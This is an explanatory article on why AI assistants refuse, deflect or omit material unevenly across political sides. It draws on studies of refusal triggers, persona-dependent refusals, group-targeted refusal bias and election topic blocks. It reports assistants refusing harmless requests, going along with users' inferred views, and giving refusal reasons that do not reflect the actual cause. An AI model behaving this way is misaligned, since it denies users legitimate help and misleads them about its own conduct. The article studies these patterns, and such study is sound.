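# How refusals and omissions make AI assistants look politically partisan

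## What refusals, deflections and omissions are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out writing tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of its own. An assistant can look politically partisan without stating an opinion. It may refuse a request from one side and grant the same request from the other, deflect a question with a stock phrase, or answer at length but omit something one side would want included.

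Suppose one person asks an assistant for a persuasive essay arguing that voters should have to show photo ID, and another asks the same assistant for one arguing that they should not. Two prompts that differ only in political direction are mirrored requests, and comparing the replies is the simplest way to see whether an assistant treats both sides alike. This pair has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Essay for photo ID | Essay against photo ID |
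|---|---|---|
| Both answered | Eight paragraphs with evidence | Eight paragraphs with evidence |
| One refused | "I can't help with that" | Eight paragraphs with evidence |
| Both deflected | "I do not provide political commentary" | "I do not provide political commentary" |
| Both answered, one thinly | Three cautious sentences | Eight paragraphs with evidence |

The two columns could just as easily change places.

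A refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, with or without a reason. It is asymmetric when one political side gets a refusal and the other gets the essay it asked for. Refusals can be hard to identify because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or agree and then do something else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judge only what the reply delivers. They sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance, and then sort the non-compliant ones by the reason the model gives: none at all, a lack of ability, the company's rules, or the wrongness of the request itself. Their test prompts asked for help with things like violent crime, so their counts are weak evidence about political essays, but the same list of reasons is useful for classifying political refusals. For example, if a user asks for an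 essay supporting photo ID laws for voters, an assistant that replies "my guidelines don't allow political essays" takes no position on those laws, while one that replies "I can't argue for laws that keep poor people from voting" does.

In a partial refusal, the assistant does some of the task and withholds the rest, or substitutes a milder one. The user who wanted an essay supporting photo ID might get two paragraphs of argument followed by an unrequested rebuttal, or a balanced overview of the debate instead of the essay. Li and colleagues would classify the overview as non-compliance, because the assistant never writes the essay. But a count of flat refusals would miss it, because the user still gets a response with some content.

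A canned deflection is a fixed or nearly fixed reply that sends the user away from a topic. In early 2024, Google's Gemini answered the question "Where is Gaza" by suggesting the user try Google Search, Quartz reported. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) count a refusal as canned when exactly the same text appears a set number of times.

An omission is relevant material missing from a reply that otherwise answers the question. Unlike a refusal or deflection, it isn't visible in the reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives two bad answers to a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. One is a deflection ("Sorry, that's beyond my current scope"). The other describes the monuments, the parades and the founding of the People's Republic, but omits the protests and massacre of 1989.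 Every sentence in the second answer could be accurate, and a reader who had never heard of the events of 1989 would be satisfied with it.

Calling something an omission requires a view of what the answer should have included. Noels and colleagues, who study how models describe political figures, had no independent list of what a description should contain, so they used agreement among models instead. If a large enough share of the replies mention that a politician is accused of a crime, they count a model's failure to mention it as an omission. This method works for facts that most models report, but it cannot detect anything that all of them leave out.

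One-sided coverage is an answer that gives one side's arguments and omits or thins out the other's when the user did not ask for one side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this "asymmetric coverage" and also excludes cases where the user asked for one side. Both users in the voter-ID pair wanted one side, so an essay without counterarguments is what they asked for. A third user who asks "Should voters have to show photo ID?" and gets only the case against has received one-sided coverage. The three-sentence essay has a different fault, which is that it is weak and missing arguments, and it looks political only when compared with the eight paragraphs the other user got. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives a similar case, a lengthy defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite, as an example of what would score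 poorly in the company's tests of Claude.

### Where a reply can be withheld

The single reply a user sees depends on several layers of work by different people, and material can be left out at any of them.

The earliest source of omissions is the training data. A company chooses which text to train on, and a model trained on few good essays for a position will probably write a weaker one, even if nobody at the company removed anything. Noels and colleagues point out that when a government has already censored the source text, the gaps can carry over into the model.

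Training on that text yields a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. The company then trains it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample replies and the model is adjusted to produce more like the highly rated ones. Anthropic also uses what it calls character training, which rewards replies that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. Noels and colleagues assume that refusals in the model's own words come from this later training. Because a model generates its words partly by chance, it may refuse a request in this way and then answer the same request a few minutes later.

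The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic uses it to give Claude explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A company can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, so it is a natural place for a quick fix after an embarrassing answer. The same model may behave differently in another company's app, which uses a different prompt.

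Filters are separate programs that check prompts before the model processes them, or replies afterwards. A prompt that trips a filter may never reach the model, and the user sees an error message or a stock line. Li and colleagues call the error message in some ways a "maximally bare refusal", since it is not even in the model's voice. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and word-for-word repeats as signs of a filter. Repeats can mislead, because several older models often gave near-template refusals of their own, as Li and colleagues found.

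Finally, the business that deploys a model can set its own rules. A tutoring company that builds on an OpenAI model, for example, can tell it not to discuss elections. OpenAI gives its own binding rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the developer (the business building on the model) and then those of the user. Its principle that no topic is off limits is a default of the lowest rank, so a developer may override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The assistant should comply, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. Governments deploy assistants too. Weissert reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) that the White House made its America.gov chatbot stop answering some political questions.

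### Model specifications and grader models

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI tells its models that they should generally fulfil requests for arguments from any point on the opinion spectrum, so by its standard a model should write both voter-ID essays. It lists refusing to argue that cities should cap buildings at three stories as a violation. These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, chiefly on other matters such as teenagers and false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

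A specification describes how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what they actually do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the text up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and that training can inadvertently teach things that conflict with it. The text also covers only the model, while users deal with a product that includes monitoring, policy enforcement and features such as memory. A refusal that contradicts the specification could therefore come from a training accident, a filter or a developer's instruction, and readers cannot tell which from the document alone.

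Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers and companies often use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's replies against written instructions. Graders handle crude distinctions well but finer ones less reliably. The grader that Li and colleagues used matched their human labels 95% of the time on whether a reply complied, but only 83% of the time on whether a non-compliant reply gave real substitute help. It also refused to classify a few replies. Graders have similar trouble with thin essays, so any score for even-handedness depends partly on the choice of grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two grader models differed over some pairs of replies, and Anthropic suspects that Claude, as grader, put more weight on whether the two replies matched in substance and presentation.

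### Uneven treatment, intent and perceived slant

In public arguments about partisan assistants, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the assistant treated the sides unevenly, whether anyone meant it to, and whether people see a political leaning in the reply. The third question is about perceived slant, the leaning that people attribute to a reply, whatever its cause.

Google disabled Gemini's image generator in February 2024 after users found it hesitant to produce images of white people, even for prompts about Vikings and British kings. Many accused Google of tuning it to advance a political agenda, while Google called the results a mistake, according to Quartz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests that training may have overcorrected for racial bias. The results were clearly uneven and made people angry, but they were weak evidence that Google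 had a political motive.

In the voter-ID pair, uneven treatment, partisan intent and perceived bias can each occur without the other two. Suppose the training data held many polished essays against photo ID and few in favour, so the assistant writes eight paragraphs for the user who wants an essay against it and three sentences for the user who wants one in favour. The treatment is uneven, though nobody planned it and neither user notices, because neither sees the other's essay.

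An employee who dislikes photo-ID laws might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to argue for them weakly. If the model fails to follow it, the essays for and against the laws come out equally strong, even though the employee meant to bias the assistant.

An assistant can seem politically slanted even when it treats both sides the same and the company behind it intends no bias. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of photo ID requirements, another asks for an essay against them, and the assistant gives both the same stock reply instead of an essay. The company may have wanted only to stay out of politics. But each user sees only their own reply, so the first may well conclude that the company opposes photo ID, and the second may conclude that it supports it.

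Some would object that refusing both sides equally is still political. In its Model Spec, OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. On this view, in a state that already requires photo ID to vote, deflecting requests from both sides would favor people who support the law. The objection has merit, but the effect of refusing is a separate question from whether the assistant wrote an essay for one side but not the other.

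Unevenness, intent and perceived slant each require different evidence. Mirrored requests can reveal unevenness. Establishing intent requires instructions, internal documents or testimony, which outsiders rarely have. Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" throughout their study but say that it need not be deliberate, because intent is often impossible to assess. To find out whether readers perceive a slant, researchers have to ask them.

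### Why the matter grew

About half of US adults now use chatbots, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter use them daily. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that only 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in October 2026 were using chatbots for election information, though that is still some 20 million people in a country of more than 260 million adults. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Quartz observed that a search engine returns links to other people's pages, whereas a chatbot's answer looks more like the company speaking for itself.

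Companies have made promises that users can hold them to. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. Both have published tests of their own models. Anthropic released its method in November 2025, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. A White House order had already sought to limit federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings, conservatives object to bias in mainstream chatbots, while liberals object to the industry's closeness to the administration. When Anthropic released its mirrored requests, which it calls "paired prompts", it acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure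 bot bias* (2025).

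## How an assistant comes to refuse one side more than the other

An assistant can refuse one side more often even when nobody at the company chose a side. The usual cause is safety training. Developers want a model to decline requests for hateful posts, harassment or misinformation, so they train it on many examples of such requests being refused. The model learns to refuse whatever resembles those examples, and political requests resemble them to different degrees. An essay calling for mass deportation shares vocabulary with hateful posts about immigrants, while an essay calling for a higher minimum wage resembles almost none of the examples. On other issues, left-wing requests are more likely to be refused. An essay defending a riot as legitimate protest, for instance, reads more like incitement than an essay defending the police does.

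### How refusals spread to harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful training queries, including one in which a user wants help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the fakery is objectionable, but the training pairs a refusal with the whole sentence, including "Can you help me" and "create a video", so the model may come to associate those words with refusing too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

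To measure the effect, researchers had another model remove the harmful intent from the training queries and keep everything else. A query about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". Before safety training, a version of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual refusals refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the researchers mixed in ordinary questions with helpful answers and gave them four-fifths of the weight, it still refused 71%. It also refused 45% of looser paraphrases, which had less in common with the original queries.

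*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model began refusing ordinary prompts early, while it was learning to refuse toxic ones. Its probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each training reply into a stock refusal statement and the explanation that follows, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to refusals of harmless requests.

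None of these experiments was about politics. But a request only has to resemble those the assistant has learned to refuse to be refused itself, so the same thing probably happens with requests for essays on immigration or policing.

### One threshold, two refusal rates

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an assistant gives every request a risk score from 0 to 1 and refuses anything above 0.50. Requests from side A average 0.30, and requests from side B average 0.40. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.10.

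For side A, the threshold is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.10 = 2 standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution the assistant refuses 2.3% of requests. For side B, the threshold is only 1 standard deviation above the average, and the assistant refuses 15.9%. It therefore refuses B's requests about seven times as often as A's, although the averages differ by only a tenth of the scale.

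Moving the threshold changes the picture in a way that can mislead.

| Threshold | A's requests refused | B's requests refused | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 34.1 points | 3 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points | 7 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 17 to 1 |

If the company relaxes the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, almost everybody on side B is better off. The company can truthfully say that the gap between the sides has shrunk from 13.6 points to 2.1, but a critic can point out that the ratio has more than doubled.

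A real assistant that refuses in its own words has no single number to compare with a cut-off, though its probability of refusing rises with resemblance in much the same way. Separate classifiers do produce such numbers. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), a comparison of conservative forums, uses one that scores the toxicity of posts from 0 to 1 and treats scores of 0.5 or below as not toxic.

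### Whether one rule for everyone is neutral

Some people consider the threshold neutral because it is the same for everyone, while others argue that a rule is not neutral, whatever its wording, if it leads an assistant to refuse one side seven times as often. People have had the same argument about social media for years. Reason reported in 2024 that JD Vance attributed the heavier moderation of conservatives to political bias. A study published in Nature that year offered another explanation.

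*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend Trump supporters as Biden supporters. But the Trump supporters also shared far more links to untrustworthy sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites. An unbiased policy could therefore have produced the gap, so the suspensions alone don't show whether Twitter's policy was biased.

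Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern on X's Community Notes, where ordinary users decide what is misleading. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) attributes the difference to the supply of news. People on both sides share what fits their partisan identity, but more of the low-quality outlets are on the right, so the same motive leads people there to share more misinformation. *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation* (2020) argues that platforms would be biased if they forced their countermeasures to affect both sides equally.

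*Spiral of Silence* (2025) argues that a moderation rule can ignore ideology completely and still have ideological effects. It uses a mathematical model of a platform that removes only toxic posts. Readers of both ideologies benefit from the removals, but the remaining posts lean towards one group's views, and stricter moderation widens the gap between the two groups.

Both arguments assume the scores are accurate, and they may not be. Suppose that in the threshold example B's requests are no riskier than A's, with a true average of 0.30, but the scorer adds 0.10 to each of them. The assistant still refuses 2.3% of A's requests and 15.9% of B's, but it is now treating equally risky requests unequally.

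There is some evidence that scores can pick up a political tilt from the people who supply the labels. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans, Democrats and independents judged whether the same comments on LGBTQ+ news were positive or negative towards LGBTQ+ people, and their labels differed by party. Models trained on each group's labels reproduced the differences. Three models with no such training, including GPT-4o-mini, agreed more with Democrats and independents than with Republicans. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), a small Llama model flagged more posts as hate speech when told to take on a left-wing persona than when told to take on a right-wing one, whichever political group the posts attacked.

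The defence that both sides face the same rule is strongest for misinformation, where even raters from the disadvantaged side agree about which sites are bad. It is weaker for hate and offensiveness, because raters divide by party on those. It also carries over imperfectly from social media to assistants. Twitter suspended people for what they had posted, while a user who asks for an essay supporting photo ID at polling stations hasn't said anything false.

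### Refusals that depend on who seems to be asking

An assistant may also answer the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested this on GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time and has long been superseded. Each conversation began with a short biography, for instance of a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest, followed by a sensitive request. The political requests covered 15 issues on which Gallup had found Americans most divided.

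GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time when the user persona was conservative and 76% of the time when it was liberal. It refused left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative personas and 40% for liberal ones. The researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with a user's expressed views. A simple average over the two kinds of request gives 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals, so the two groups had similar refusal rates overall. Users were refused more often when they wanted the other side's arguments, as a conservative student might when preparing to argue the liberal case in a debate.

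These rates are far higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some test personas and answered for others. The differences between personas therefore matter more than the rates themselves.

GPT-3.5 also reacted to indirect clues about a user's politics. Li, Chen and Saphra calculated how closely each persona's pattern of refusals correlated with that of declared conservatives, then subtracted its correlation with that of declared liberals. By this measure, the model treated older personas as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and white personas as more conservative than Black ones. It also tended to treat American football fans more like conservatives the more Republican their team's real fanbase was, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most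 often, 7 points more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on right-leaning requests and 10 points more on left-leaning ones. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wrote a rule about Chargers fans, so this uneven treatment was probably unintended.

The researchers acknowledge that the design was artificial. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and people seldom introduce themselves before asking a question. But assistants that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information about their users.

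In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They mainly studied ideological mimicry, in which a model's stated position moves towards the user's. They combined 2,700 user biographies, which varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education, with survey questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and Gaza, and asked the models to answer on a five-point scale. A refusal here means declining to give a political opinion. Some developers may want that, so a high refusal rate is not a fault in itself. The important question is whether the rate varies with the user, and in three models it clearly did.

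| Model | Conservative personas | Neutral personas | Liberal personas | Most refused race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% | Indigenous, 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | White, 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | White, 22.0% |

All three models refused conservatives more often than liberals, but their responses to neutral personas, which declared no political leaning, suggest that the gap arose in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B refused conservatives almost exactly as often as neutral personas and refused liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused both groups more often than neutral personas, with a larger increase for conservatives.

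Race had no consistent effect. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous personas far more often than any others, whose refusal rates were all between 25% and 31%. The other two models refused white personas most often. The topic mattered more than any of these differences for Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 72% of the questions on abortion and 2.5% of those on Ukraine.

Most of the other models showed little of this. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the time, and no trait of the persona changed that rate by more than five percentage points. Apart from the two Llamas, the open-weight models refused less than 1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused outright only 5.4% of the time, but it often wrote an overview of the issue without giving the rating. Even after retries, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had no usable rating from it for 47% of prompts with conservative personas and 37% of those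 with liberal ones.

The researchers did not identify a cause. One possible explanation comes from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), in which six models answered survey questions for different askers. Their answers moved noticeably to the right when the asker was described as a conservative Republican, but hardly changed when the asker was described as a progressive. The paper attributes this to the models assuming a left-leaning asker unless told otherwise. If so, a conservative biography is further from the default, and that might also affect what the models refuse. This is a guess, because the paper measured answers and not refusals.

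Refusals also depend on things other than politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested several models on questions from Swiss popular votes. Gemini refused 98% of the questions when the prompt was brief and in German, and 13% when the prompt included full context. A tester who tried only the brief version would have concluded that Gemini does not discuss Swiss votes.

### Personas that the model speaks for

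Some studies use "persona" in another sense, to mean a person whose answer the model is asked to give. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models how, say, a Muslim or a woman would label a piece of text. They tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas on three tasks. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was unwarranted.

The average refusal rate was 1.4% for a logic task, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness. Across the tasks, models refused most often when speaking as a Black person (14.7%) or a white person (12.3%) and much less often as a man (4.3%) or an able-bodied person (4.2%). But the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that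 earlier work therefore overestimated the effect of personas. None of their personas was political, but the same caution applies to political tests, since a striking result from one model may not hold for another.

### Refusals that depend on whom the request is about

The people discussed in a request can matter as much as the person making it. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a blog post saying a group does not deserve healthcare. They filled each template with each of 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If refusals depended only on the harm requested, each model would refuse at the same rate for every group.

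In a sample of 500 replies that people checked by hand, the models refused about 86% of the time, partially refused 10% and complied 4%. On religion, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists, with Christians and atheists also near the bottom. Mexicans were always among the three most refused nationalities, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. Every model except GPT-4o refused more often when the target was transgender men or women than when it was other men or women. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

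A conservative who notices that an assistant will mock Christians but not Muslims has found a real pattern, at least in models of that generation. The most likely explanation, which the study did not test, is that hate speech examples in training data mostly target minorities, so the model learned to associate harm with the names of those groups. It would then have failed to generalize from those examples to other groups, which would look like favouritism to users.

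Developers using Gemini can set a filter to block replies that it classifies as likely to be unsafe. Khorramrouz and Levy ran their prompts with the filter off and then with it set to block only high-probability harm, and the mix of refusals and compliance hardly changed. This suggests that most of Gemini's refusals on these prompts came from something other than the filter, probably the model's own training.

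### Company policy, local law and commercial caution

Sometimes a company deliberately makes its assistant refuse. It may block a whole topic, such as elections, for everyone, or forbid a particular claim, such as that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. A rule against that claim doesn't mention a party, but most of the requests it blocks will come from Trump's supporters, and whoever wrote it would know that. They could still think the rule is right because the claim is false. They may not intend to disadvantage the people who make the claim, but the people refused may not care about their intent.

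Governments can impose limits as well. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, use "censorship" for refusals that suppress politically sensitive content, often because of regulation or outside pressure. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model, refuses a question sensitive in China but answers one sensitive in France. Developers can build such limits into any layer of the assistant, from the training data to the filter. A company that serves many countries may also find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rule everywhere than to maintain separate versions.

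Companies may make an assistant cautious for commercial reasons, even when no law or written policy requires it. An offensive answer can end up in a screenshot seen by millions, while a needless refusal annoys one user. Google faced public outrage in 2024 and had to stop Gemini from generating images of people. If a company expects more outrage over one kind of mistake than another, its staff will test for that kind more often and train harder against it. Over time, these choices could make an assistant more guarded towards one side, even if they were only meant to avoid bad publicity.

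### Why outputs rarely reveal the cause

If an outsider finds that an assistant refuses 2.3% of side A's requests and 15.9% of side B's, the replies alone won't show why. Side B may ask for riskier things, the scorer may rate B's requests as riskier than they are, or the company may have forbidden something that B's supporters often say.

Yadav and colleagues tried to distinguish safety refusals from censorship using 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them based on tweets that Twitter had removed under its own policies or at a government's request. They reduced each prompt to its subject and asked, in effect, "Can you answer questions about this?" Since that question contains nothing harmful, they counted a refusal as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested refused some of these questions. But the experiments on refusal triggers suggest that a model may refuse a harmless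 question about Tibet because the word appeared in training examples that ended in a refusal. The test therefore shows that a model refuses too much, but not whether anyone intended it to.

A refusal may also depend on whether the user's premise seems believable. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of prompts about international conflicts, with the countries' roles swapped between the two versions. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B had similar overall refusal rates, 21% and 22%, but Qwen refused just one of the two versions in 18% of pairs, compared with under 4% for GPT-OSS. The paper suggests that models refuse the version that seems less plausible, whichever country it favours, but does not test this directly. It also notes that users would still get unequal analyses.

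Control requests can rule out some explanations. *PowerBench* (2026) tests 24 models on requests that would shift power and compares each model's refusals with its refusals of control requests. How much a model refuses depends mostly on the model, not the subject. A model that refuses many political prompts may therefore just refuse many requests of every kind. To test other explanations, researchers need access that companies seldom give, such as access to the system prompt, the filter's scores, or versions of the model saved at successive stages of training. By comparing those versions, they could see when the unevenness first appeared.

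Asking a model why it refused is a poor way to find the cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested models with requests for harmful content and found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and only 6% mentioned a policy. But companies train models to refuse, so a refusal that gives an ethical reason may well result from a company rule.

A model produces its explanation for a refusal the same way it produces other text, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the refusal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such explanations generally help predict what a model will do next. But it also describes a self-driving car dilemma in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose not to swerve and cited a principle of inaction. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, both models chose to swerve.

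The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is better evidence. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut this reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times, to find where it became committed to refusing. The results showed that the reasoning does influence the outcome. Even so, a sentence such as "this request is partisan, so I should decline" does not show whether the model learned that habit from a written policy or from an accident of training.

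A user can test an assistant's stated reason for refusing by making the same request for the other side. If an assistant declines to write an essay in favour of photo ID because it "never writes political persuasion", but then writes one against it, the reason it gave was false, and the user still doesn't know the real one.

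## Canned deflections on elections and political leaders

Outsiders have little idea what causes most refusals, but they can sometimes tell with canned deflections. These often come from a topic block, a rule that makes the assistant give the same reply to every question on a subject, and companies sometimes announce such rules in advance. Google did so in December 2023, eleven months before a US presidential election. Even when a company announces a block, outsiders can't see exactly which questions it covers. They find its gaps by accident, and a gap can make the assistant look partisan.

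### How a topic block works

A block needs a way to recognise the topic and a reply to send. The crudest way is a word list, with a filter that returns the stock reply if a prompt contains "election" or a candidate's name. A list containing "Trump" would catch "Is Trump too old to be president?" but miss "Is the president too old?"

A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, handles rephrased questions better because it doesn't depend on particular words. But a small change of wording can still move a borderline question from one category to another. A company can also instruct the model in the system prompt, for example with "do not provide political commentary". The model then has to interpret "commentary", and it may treat the same question differently on two occasions. "Who won the 2020 election?" is difficult for any of these methods because it asks for a plain fact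 about a political subject.

Microsoft's Copilot assistant first runs the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and the system prompt through several classifiers (Microsoft, 2026). If the prompt passes, Copilot decides whether to search the web and which model should answer. Microsoft's account covers harmful content in general and includes no rule about elections, but a company could block election questions at the same point.

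Blocks on election questions often cover more than they need to. *How I Tricked Microsoft Copilot into Reporting Election Results* (Virtualization Review, 2024) describes asking Copilot for the outcome of a recent vote on a library issue. Copilot replied, "I'm afraid talking about elections is out of bounds for me!" That refusal did little to protect anyone from false claims about the presidential race.

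### Missing names and other languages

Blocks can also cover too little. In September 2024, videos spread online of people asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why they should vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Alexa replied that it could not promote a particular candidate when asked about Trump, but it gave reasons to vote for Harris and praised her record. Amazon called this an error and said it had quickly fixed it.

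According to press accounts of a briefing that Amazon gave to House Judiciary Committee staff, the company had written manual overrides for questions about Trump and Joe Biden, but not for questions about Harris, because few people had been asking Alexa about her. Biden had been the expected Democratic candidate until he withdrew in July. The treatment was uneven, but an out-of-date list would explain it without any wish to help Harris. If the Republicans had changed candidates that summer instead, the same oversight would have favoured them. This explanation is plausible, though it comes from Amazon.

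How often a chatbot blocks election questions can also depend on the language used. In *Chatbots: (S)elected Moderation* (2024), AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, sent election questions to three chatbots and counted how often a block stopped the answer. Gemini blocked 98% of them and Copilot about half, while the web version of ChatGPT had no additional election block. For questions about the European Parliament elections, Copilot's rate varied widely by language.

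| Language of the question | Share that Copilot blocked |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| German | 28% |
| Dutch, Greek, Romanian, Swedish | Under 30% each |

Copilot answered German speakers 72% of the time and English speakers 10% of the time. It is hard to see a political motive for this gap, and the most likely explanation is that Microsoft built and tested the block mainly in English. The gap could still have political effects. In Belgium, Dutch speakers and French speakers mostly vote for different parties, and Copilot would have answered far more of the Dutch speakers' questions.

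AI Forensics also found that Gemini's block applied only to the web version. Developers who reached the same model through Google's programming interface got answers, so the block was probably a separate layer rather than something the model had learned.

The most troubling language gap is that Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in early 2024, consistently refused Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) put political questions to Bard, ChatGPT and Bing Chat in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They compared questions about Putin's government with questions about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians. Bard refused the Russian questions about Putin even when Google Search would have supplied the information, so a lack of available information can't explain the refusals.

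Bard's behaviour generally matched censorship guidelines that the Russian authorities had reportedly issued, known from leaks connected to Yandex, a Russian search company. Bard was also more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. This doesn't show that Google followed the guidelines, since it might have blocked the subject only because it was worried about wartime falsehoods in Russian. But Russian speakers who asked about Putin still got the result a censor would have wanted. When Urman and Makhortykh later tested Gemini, they found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

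### America.gov

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal services, on 29 September 2026. Its National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer from about 29,000 government websites, according to Stan (2026) in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

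On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, the causes of climate change and whether he could be elected again. Some of its answers later changed. The table combines replies reported by Weissert, by Lotz in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), and by The Straits Times in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

| When | Subject of the question | Reply | Source |
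|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at launch | Fraud in the 2020 election | No widespread fraud that changed the outcome | Weissert |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | The 2020 election, Trump's impeachments, his felony convictions | It couldn't answer "political questions" | Weissert |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | The winner in 2020 | "I do not provide political commentary, including election results" | Lotz |
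| 30 September, from Arkansas | The winner in 2020 | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 | Lotz |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | The winner in 2020, the Capitol attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Answers much like those at launch | Lotz |

Responses also varied with the wording of the question. In Florida, one of Lotz's colleagues asked who won the 2020 election, then asked what federal sources say about who won, and got different responses.

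David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal Office of Personnel Management, offered Lotz several benign explanations. A factual question on a charged subject might be right at the edge of what the model treats as too political, so the reply varies by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, so one person could receive a reply generated for someone else.

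Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the site's guardrails might also be aligning its output with what the president or his party wants.

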